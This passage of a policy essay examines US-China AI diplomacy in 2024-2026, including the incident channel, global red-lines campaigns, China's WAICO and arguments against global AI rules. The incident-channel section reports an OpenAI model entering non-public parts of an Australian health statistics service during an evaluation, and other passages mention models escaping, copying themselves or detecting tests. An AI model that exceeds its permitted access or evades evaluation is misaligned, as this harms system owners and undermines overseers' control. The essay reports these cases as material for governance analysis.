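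That recommendation is sensible, but the poll supports it less firmly than the ranking suggests. The former officials put only nuclear risk and software repair above 50%, so they gave the three recommended topics even odds at best. Those topics ranked highly because respondents thought them important or because the Track II group was optimistic about them. A diplomat who wanted an early success might do better to start with software repair.

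Thirteen people is also a small sample. If one of the seven former officials had changed a rating by two points, the group's average would have moved by almost 0.3. Kimmel found the officials through professional contacts, and the others through contacts and referrals, so the answers may reflect one circle of acquaintances. The officials were all American, so their feasibility ratings are partly guesses about what Beijing would accept.

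The respondents were rating topics for a dialogue, so the poll does not measure how many former diplomats think a treaty is hopeless. Kimmel's own judgement is that treaties are unlikely in the near term. Kimmel calls scenarios like Plan A "wide-eyed", because Beijing may see such a deal as a covert way to contain China and is reluctant to offer the openness that arms control requires. China appears to be building towards nuclear parity with the United States instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, and Kimmel expects it to treat AI the same way.

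### Chips for safety

To get more out of Beijing, the United States could let China buy better AI chips in exchange for safety commitments, such as limits on Chinese open-weight models. MacCarthy and Schonander say Washington should not even contemplate this trade. Sheehan's parallel approach also excludes it, because in such a trade each side acts only in return for the other's concession.

Almost all of China's models are open, a strategy the country chose to embed them widely at home and abroad. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see any pressure to change this as a backdoor attempt to hold back its industry. Washington would also be asking for something it does not do itself, since the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 praised the "geostrategic value" of open models. The bargain is also badly matched, because a government could drop its safety promise overnight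 and still use the chips already delivered for years.

The trade would also tie the safety talks to export controls, one of the most bitter disputes between the two countries. McGuire wants much tighter controls but thinks the safety dialogue should leave them out. Kimmel would keep them in the economic talks, where officials already discuss them.

The best argument for a trade is that Beijing's complaints are about chips. Chinese officials raised the chip controls at the first official talks on AI, and it is hard to keep a subject off the agenda when one side cares about it that much. But the chips Washington is now willing to sell might not win many concessions. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200 because they were trying to develop their own chips, AsiaOne reported. To tempt Beijing, Washington would probably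 have to offer something better, but members of Congress want to tighten the rules.

Access to American models raises a similar difficulty. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. It gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems. The scheme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries but included no Chinese institutions, and Anthropic turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. Chinese banks and hospitals presumably run some of the same faulty software, so letting them repair it would reduce a danger that both countries share. Triolo considers the idea "politically radioactive" in Washington, and MacCarthy and Schonander leave it off their agenda. The software repair that Kimmel's former officials thought feasible would have to work around this, perhaps by sharing the vulnerabilities but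 not the model.

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI on 14 May 2024, in Geneva. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. The meeting produced no joint statement, shared project or new rules. MacCarthy and Schonander blame this on the mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials, which let the conversation drift into politics and trade.

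Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* is milder and more detailed. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the delegation, but the science and industry ministries also took part in a supporting role. Beijing treated the meeting as one more way to steady the whole relationship, much like its earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about chip controls. China also wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, which the United States would not endorse.

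If this account is right, adding Chinese engineers to match the delegations better would have helped only if the Chinese government had wanted a technical discussion. Still, both sides called the talks constructive and said they wanted to continue, and Geopolitechs describes the meeting as an early step that was unlikely to produce immediate results.

Six months later, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had said so together. AI Safety in China credits the Geneva talks with producing this statement. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its policy conditional on the other's. Each had its own reasons to keep humans in charge, and they only had to negotiate the timing and setting of the announcement.

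Both accounts could be true. If each government suspects that the other might let a machine launch its missiles, learning that they have the same policy is useful, even if neither gives anything up. But the statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could still interpret radar data or recommend targets to the people who decide. Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. According to AI Safety in China, Sun proposes working out more detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks, and including Britain, France and Russia. Washington and Beijing did not follow up in that way, and held no further formal talks on AI risks before the summit of May 2026.

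### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) lists no topics for the talks. Guo spoke broadly of improving AI governance for the good of humanity.

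The White House made no formal announcement at the time, but Trump and Bessent both discussed the subject on television. Trump said he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to impose them while the two countries were competing. Bessent was more definite, and Geopolitechs quotes him as promising "a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. The American version was therefore narrower than the Chinese one from the beginning, because it covered misuse but not loss of control.

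Bessent thought the talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. In July, sources told Reuters that Bessent would lead an American delegation in September and that the participants and agenda were still undecided (Quartz, 2026). In early September, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026).

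On 20 September Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. According to Berkowitz, Bessent focused on creating an incident channel in his meetings with Chinese officials that weekend. The Chinese account of the New York talks is mostly about trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has AI in its headline but covers it only in the closing sentence, which does not mention a channel.

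Under this arrangement, economic officials of similar rank led both sides, which removed the mismatch at the Geneva talks. But it also made officials who mainly handled tariffs responsible for AI safety, which is awkward for anyone who wants to keep AI safety separate from the trade dispute.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, after which each government published its own list of results. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its list as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American and Chinese wording.

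| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of "SI" | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
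| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two versions are so similar that officials probably agreed on a common text, which each government then issued in its own wording. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but it does not appear in the Chinese list. AI is seventh of the eight items on that list, between drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas to Atlanta's zoo. Both governments referred to the "next" exchange, which implies there had already been one, presumably the New York talks.

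The governments promised to exchange views and to set up a channel. Neither version of the AI clause contains the words "minimum guardrails", so the phrase is not official wording for what they agreed. Trump said at the time of the September summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

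China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described an outcome that went beyond exchanging views. Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) quotes him as saying that the presidents had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". A month later, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), Wang told two American visitors that the countries should also discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", a goal the Trump administration does not share.

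### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". This plan resembles MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal much more than the protocol on non-state actors he had described in May did. He warned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, The Straits Times reported. China's public summary of the dialogue did not list testing or human control among the subjects, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

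Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls again. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026), a report by China's state news agency, says Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's security risks and to keep AI "always" under human control. It says Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, which is the only place the American term "super intelligence" appears. The report does not mention military decisions, the dialogue or the incident channel.

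The next day Bessent announced on CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding about military AI. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human involved. A drone that picked its own target in a border skirmish would violate the first version but perhaps not the others. Under the last version, a general could approve an operation and then let software choose thousands of targets. By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

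Xi's remark about human control fits all of these versions, but it concerns AI in general and doesn't commit China's armed forces to anything specific. It would be unwise to treat Bessent's description as an agreed text until Beijing publishes its own wording.

It is also unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. EconoTimes reported that, two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue, and the presidents did discuss AI there, so either government could count that conversation as the exchange. A conversation between presidents would be a poor substitute for a meeting where specialists compare their tests. Xi and Trump were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

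### What the incident channel still lacks

The incident channel is the most practical result so far. Bessent says it will let either government quickly warn the other of a serious incident involving its models. The governments have not said publicly who will staff it, what counts as a serious incident, or how the recipient of a warning should respond.

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have seen an intrusion from an American company's computers and would have had to guess whether Washington had ordered it. A prompt call could have settled the matter, but nobody has said whether an intrusion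 that exposed no personal records would be serious enough for one.

Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for this kind of judgement, so they could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Xiao has the same worry about malfunctioning AI systems. If the reporting threshold were low, officials would pass on every minor breach from company tests, but a high threshold would give each government an excuse to stay silent about anything embarrassing.

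A government also can't report an incident it doesn't know about. The developer will often know first, and may not want to tell its own government, let alone a foreign one. A useful warning might also reveal what a model can do or how it escaped. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with nonsensitive technical information, but expects distrust to hinder even that.

A crisis line also depends on someone answering it. Kimmel recalls that China's armed forces did not answer an American call on an existing defence line in 2023, during the dispute over a Chinese spy balloon. In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The public texts do not specify which line the governments would use if an AI system caused an incident between their forces.

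### Is talk too cheap to matter?

Critics say these talks require neither side to give anything up and so change nothing. Kimmel, who supports the talks, sets out the objection fairly. Both governments may want to talk without acting. A dialogue gives them something to announce after a difficult summit, makes them look responsible and can delay binding rules. Long negotiations also preserve existing arrangements, which is probably what Beijing wants in some areas.

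The critics can also point out that the two sides may mean different things by the same words. A joint statement about human control is easier to sign if it leaves the term undefined. At a conference in July, Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". An American engineer might take that to mean a system that obeys its operators, but as Kimmel notes, Chinese officials may also mean technology that is safe from foreign threats, which is a reason to build more of it at home.

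The record so far gives the critics considerable support. Since May 2024 the two governments have produced a statement on nuclear weapons, an understanding on military AI whose terms are unclear, a dialogue and a plan for a channel. None of these requires a company in either country to change how it trains or releases models.

Kimmel replies that such talks have to start small because neither government trusts the other. A working group could begin by sharing information that is easy to share, such as incidents each side has seen and what it learned from them, and move on to closer cooperation if that went well. Public support from the presidents matters because it protects the officials involved from accusations of being soft on the other side. Kimmel also wants Washington to invite public comments from AI companies and researchers before the talks, as it did for its new Board of Trade with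 China, since much of the expertise is outside government.

Some observers saw the September summit in this light. It produced no major breakthroughs, but Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Wu that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make stability outlast the friendship between two leaders. That is plausible, though a working group can do this only once it has members and holds meetings.

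The reply explains convincingly how diplomats build trust, and the talks take so little effort that even a small chance of preventing a misunderstanding justifies them. But the process is slow, and it took four months to get from the announcement in Beijing to a conversation in New York. If Amodei's warning about AI agents taking over the internet is even roughly right, the two governments need to decide who will answer the phone line much faster than they agreed to set it up.

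## Rules for all states: global red lines and China's own proposals

A hotline between Washington and Beijing would not help a hospital in Nairobi or a bank in Jakarta that an AI agent had hacked. Kenya and Indonesia would also have little say under the MIRI draft, since the United States and China alone would decide whom to admit to its Executive Council. Some people conclude that every state should help write the rules, because every state could suffer if the rules fail. Supporters of this view have different aims. A campaign of scientists and former politicians, most of them Western, wants governments to ban the most dangerous kinds of AI. China's government talks mostly about development and which countries get access to the technology.

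### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) is a campaign run by two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. It began in September 2025, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. Its signatories want governments to agree on red lines and have them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026.

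More than 200 people signed at the launch, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*, and by July 2026 the number had passed 300. The signatories include Bengio, the economist Joseph Stiglitz, former presidents of Ireland and Colombia, and a former head of the body that polices the ban on chemical weapons. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer signed, but none of the leading American developers signed as a company, and neither did their chief executives. Several senior Chinese academics signed, as did Z.ai, a Chinese company that builds large models.

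The organisers offer only examples of red lines and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. Some examples would restrict what people may do with AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. Others would restrict what the systems themselves can do, such as copying themselves without permission. Chinese and Western scientists had already proposed that prohibition in Beijing in 2024.

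Limits on capabilities are harder to write because someone has to decide where to set the threshold. One of the examples would forbid the uncontrolled release of AI agents that find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Whether a release would break this rule depends partly on how quickly software companies issue repairs, which the AI developer doesn't control, and partly on what "uncontrolled" means. Anthropic might have complied, because it gave Claude Mythos only to selected organisations, but a company that published the weights of an equally capable model would not have.

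The organisers also suggested a route to a treaty. States could endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and settle a fuller list at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing ministers would open them. The treaty would have a list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance and an independent body to oversee it.

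Even if every step of this route had gone to plan, governments would only have been starting to negotiate at the end of 2026, and the red lines the signatories asked for would not have been in operation. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the organisers cite as a success, took more than a decade to negotiate and another four years to come into force.

By July 2026 the campaign had talked to diplomats from more than 20 countries and held six workshops in five countries. The organisers say the same six worries came up every time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. They see this as a sign that countries may agree on what is unacceptable, but the evidence is weak. People who attend a workshop on red lines probably favour them already, and people who all worry about cyberattacks can still disagree about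 what to forbid.

In early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline, governments had not agreed on any such red lines. The closest they had come was the September request for a UN watchdog, which the United States and China did not join. When the campaign launched, Transformer had predicted that American opposition would probably keep it from having much effect. The Trump administration had complained in its AI Action Plan that too many international efforts on AI "advocated for burdensome regulations".

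The organisers point out that determined middle powers have made treaties without the great powers before, including the 1997 ban on landmines and the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons. The landmine ban is the more encouraging example, because a country that gives up its mines makes its own fields safer whatever others do. But no country with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear ban, so it has not removed any warheads. Frontier AI looks more like the nuclear case. A UN scientific panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, so a treaty among all the other countries would cover only about a tenth of it.

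### The Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to work through the G20, which includes both the United States and China. He first proposed this in September 2026, presenting Britain as an "honest broker", according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

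Burnham's immediate reason was a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which he quotes the letter. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham also said that Britain's cybersecurity centre had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

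The Compact would rest on four principles, which *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

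None of these is a red line, because none forbids a company from building anything. Getting AI to do what people want is the central unsolved problem of alignment research, so requiring it in an agreement wouldn't show developers how to comply. The principles on openness and outside checks are more practical. Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the companies, which is close to what Amodei had proposed in September.

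Burnham called the principles the start of a conversation, and the details may follow. The AI Security Institute was due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. But the G20 works by consensus and its communiqués aren't legally binding, so the Compact would almost certainly be a political commitment. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's coverage, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable among the obstacles.

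Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that the British government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. It has since decided to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This makes some sense because most frontier developers are abroad, but it means Burnham will be asking other governments to accept guardrails that Britain has not yet imposed on the companies it can regulate.

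### What Beijing asks for

China set out its position most fully in July 2025, at its annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) has 13 points. The first seven are about growth and what it requires: innovation, the use of AI in industry, data centres, open-source software, data and energy. Safety is the tenth point, the UN's role is the eleventh, and help for poorer countries is the twelfth.

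The safety point calls for timely risk assessments, a system for testing AI, different rules for different levels of risk, and cooperation on sharing information and responding to emergencies. A British or American safety official could accept nearly all of it. But the plan doesn't mention superintelligence or propose a ban, a threshold or an inspector.

President Xi's speech at the same conference a year later puts more emphasis on safety. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, called for laws, technical monitoring and early warning to keep AI "always under human control". He also wanted governments to keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control", a phrase the 2025 plan does not contain. China's public language has moved closer to that of Western safety researchers, whether or not its leaders act on such warnings.

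Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". He did not suggest slowing down, and most of the speech is about advancing AI. Beijing presents safety as one of the conditions for developing AI quickly and spreading it widely. These texts contain very little support for a halt in AI development.

The speech also shows why safety is hard to separate from the dispute over chips. In the same passage as his remarks on human control, Xi said countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a phrase Chinese officials commonly use to criticise US export controls. American negotiators see the controls as a security measure, whereas Xi presents such measures as putting one country's security above everyone else's. The Action Plan makes a similar but milder call for fewer "technology barriers".

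Beijing wants the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI. It presents this as a matter of fairness, and Xi warned of a "new historical injustice" if poorer countries are left behind. The UN also suits China's interests. Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, the United States has no veto there, and most members are developing countries that want access to AI more than limits on it.

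Xi also promised that, over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, open AI cooperation centres with six regional groups, including the African Union, and give 30 countries a weather-warning system that uses AI. The training offer is small, since dividing the places evenly among the 134 members of the G77, the developing countries' group at the UN, would give each country seven or eight a year. China's free open-weight models have probably done much more for these countries.

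### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also founded its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among them. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) adds Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela. Another five countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

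The ministry describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI. In describing the agreement, it mentions no power to inspect developers, set binding limits or punish members. When China first proposed the organisation, a foreign ministry official said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. WAICO is based on a treaty, but China has said nothing about it to suggest that the treaty restricts frontier AI.

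*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports on a private discussion of WAICO at Brookings in July. Speakers called WAICO more an exercise in optics than a source of clear commitments, and noted that no Western country had joined. They also said that few African countries had, which seems to be wrong. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten African states among the founders, about a third of the total. The criticism about commitments is stronger, but a government with few chips and engineers may reasonably care more about training and equipment than about rules for companies in California.

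China's calling the UN the main channel is in some tension with its setting up a separate organisation in Shanghai. China says WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Still, the host country of a new body usually has more influence over its staff and agenda than it would have at the UN in New York or Geneva.

### All 193 states in Geneva

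Ten days before the signing in Shanghai, the UN held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. It was the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states, along with companies, researchers and campaigners. The red lines campaign had hoped the meeting would produce an agreed list of prohibitions. Tanner and colleagues mention no such list in their account of the meeting, and some participants in the Brookings discussion thought the meeting had stayed abstract.

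The consultations beforehand, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, help to explain why. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI. Most other groups put safety first. This is awkward for the campaign because governments would have to sign a treaty. If all states wrote the rules together, the result might look more like China's Action Plan than a list of red lines.

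The United States sent a working-level speaker, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who talked about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. The EU sent a more senior official, who warned against a race to the bottom.

Tanner and colleagues see a widening divide between the United States and China, as each gathers partners for its own project. While China was preparing WAICO, the United States was expanding Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Pax Silica had 24 signatories by the end of June. Several people at the Brookings discussion feared that the two projects would encourage everyone to think of AI governance as a contest between two camps. But Kazakhstan has signed up to both, joining Pax Silica in June and signing the WAICO agreement three weeks later.

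The participants also saw some convergence on what the risks are. They noted that Chinese AI law now includes the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk used in international safety reports. The deeper disagreement is over who should make the rules and which technologies countries should share.

### Why scientists find it easier to agree

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) records a much more detailed agreement. It came out of a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and of Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, all speaking for themselves.

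They agreed on which problems researchers most need to solve. These include testing a model that can tell it is being tested, stopping people from removing safeguards from open-weight models, and checking that an AI system used to supervise other AI is trustworthy. The 2026 edition also gives more weight to preparing society for failures, because misuse and accidents have grown despite efforts to prevent them. It warns that a major biological attack using AI may be possible "within months or years".

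Shared research, like Sheehan's parallel approach, is easier than shared limits because neither side has to trust the other or give up much. Casper and Mindermann compare it to Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but share safety information. The Singapore group also excluded policy research, so nobody had to discuss how large a training run should be or who would inspect it.

Safety research can also bring commercial or military advantages, though. Casper and Mindermann say that doubts about reliability are among the main things holding back the use of AI agents, so making agents more reliable would help companies sell more of them. An army might want more reliable agents too. Countries may therefore keep some of the most useful research to themselves.

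Some of the research could make a later treaty easier. The priorities include red lines for loss of control that are clear enough to test, and hardware features that would let a company or state prove it was keeping a promise without revealing its secrets. But Casper and Mindermann also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Developers in those cases lacked a strong enough incentive to use them, which more research won't provide.

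### All states or two?

The most obvious objection to involving every state is that it takes too long. The UN will hold the second session of its Global Dialogue in May 2027, ten months after the first, and has not yet authorised a third. According to the UN's scientific panel, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it will grow roughly three- to sixfold between the two sessions.

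Universal agreements can also be vague. The Global Call's organisers say some red lines already exist, such as a 2021 UNESCO recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. All 193 UNESCO members, including China, adopted it, but it isn't binding. A universal treaty can still be strict if governments are willing to work on it for long enough. The Chemical Weapons Convention has nearly universal membership, and its inspectors have overseen the destruction of all the stockpiles its members declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

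A deal between the United States and China would be quicker, but under the Vienna Convention it would not bind any state that had not consented to it. The two would still need help from the countries that supply the chip industry. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms make most of the specialised memory that AI chips require. The Dutch and South Korean governments might resent enforcing limits they had no part in writing, and other governments might start their own AI projects. Working through the UN would not fully solve this problem either, because Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC is based, is not a member.

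The history of nuclear weapons suggests combining the two approaches. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other states then negotiated changes before it opened for signature the next year. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they were promised access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. Many feel the nuclear powers never kept their promise to pursue disarmament.

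An AI treaty could offer a similar exchange, with poorer countries accepting limits in return for access to computing power and models. It would probably have to begin with the United States and China. Participants in the Brookings discussion expected little from the General Assembly unless those two countries first cooperated on specific problems. So far China is offering access without requiring limits. Many members of Pax Silica are still asking the United States for assurance that they will keep their access to American frontier models.

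## Keep the lead and accept no limits, or agree with allies first

Any treaty on frontier AI would need an American president's support, and Donald Trump opposes any global rules on AI. His administration explained its position most fully in February 2026, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told other governments that "we totally reject global governance of AI".

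Some opponents of a treaty with China do want rules. Anthropic wants democracies to stay well ahead in AI and set the rules, then deal with Beijing from a position of strength. Other strategists have little confidence in agreements and would rely on each country's ability to sabotage the other's AI projects.

### Why the Trump administration rejects global rules

Kratsios's first reason is lost growth. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he thinks could have made the world much richer if countries had not abandoned it for decades. His second is that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. His third is sovereignty. He thinks joining an international scheme is either an empty gesture or "a sacrifice of national self-determination", and he would rather each government made rules to suit its own people.

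Much of Kratsios's speech also promoted a programme to export American AI, and countries that buy it will depend on American suppliers. But treaty supporters should take seriously his worry that central control over AI "in the name of safety" makes tyranny more likely. The MIRI draft would let American and Chinese officials approve training runs, interview researchers and restrict what they study, and China is a one-party state that already censors its own citizens. Someone who fears tyranny more than runaway AI could reasonably prefer the race to such a treaty.

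In September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He conceded that guardrails were possible but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers "that won't happen". *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence* (Irish Times, 2026) reports that he called attempts to limit AI part of a "sick conspiracy" and himself the only guardrail it needs.

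Trump repeated this position at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November. He said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). He described the technology as "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports that in the same speech he called AI the biggest technological change since the industrial revolution and said he was proud that the United States led the world in it.

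These remarks make sense together if AI is a contest with one winner and its worst dangers are imaginary. In that case, a limit that slowed the United States could lose it the contest without preventing any disaster. But Trump offered no evidence that the dangers won't happen, and the rest of his position depends heavily on that claim.

In practice the administration is less absolute. It joined China and dozens of other countries in endorsing the New Delhi summit declaration (Brookings, *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*), and it agreed to the incident channel with Beijing. In June 2026 it also temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, according to Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026). The administration evidently accepts talks, general statements and restrictions of its own, but it refuses limits that other countries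 would help to set.

### David Sacks on cartels and queues

David Sacks, an investor, was Trump's AI "czar" until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers. He mostly attacks proposals for American regulation, but his objections matter for a treaty too, because each country would need a regulator to enforce it at home.

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Regulatory capture means companies bend regulation to their own advantage. Sacks thinks Anthropic frightens the government into writing rules that rich companies can afford to follow but start-ups can't. At the end of November 2026 he objected on similar grounds to a proposed safety threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Leading models use about 100 times that much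 computing, so the rule would also burden much smaller developers, according to *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to favour smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. That is a fair answer for national licensing, but not for a worldwide ceiling, which has to bind everyone who reaches it. Under the MIRI draft, Anthropic and OpenAI could keep selling their existing models, but no newcomer could train a rival. Sacks's complaint about capture therefore applies to a halt too, even though a halt would stop the leading companies from building anything better.

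Sacks also said that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers and are notorious for their queues. He wrote that making models wait for approval would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints". Kahn objects that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, and that the United States won the Cold War with fairly strict rules on nuclear material. The labelling example is weak, since such a law hardly slows the development of a new model. The nuclear example is better, because it shows that a country can regulate a dangerous technology strictly and still compete in it.

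When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown in September, Sacks told them to go ahead, arguing that the two companies could avoid building superintelligence simply by agreeing not to (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He rejected the antitrust exemption they wanted, which he said would let them "form a cartel", and he wanted product liability, rather than an approval process, to keep them in check. The administration later dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Sacks told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

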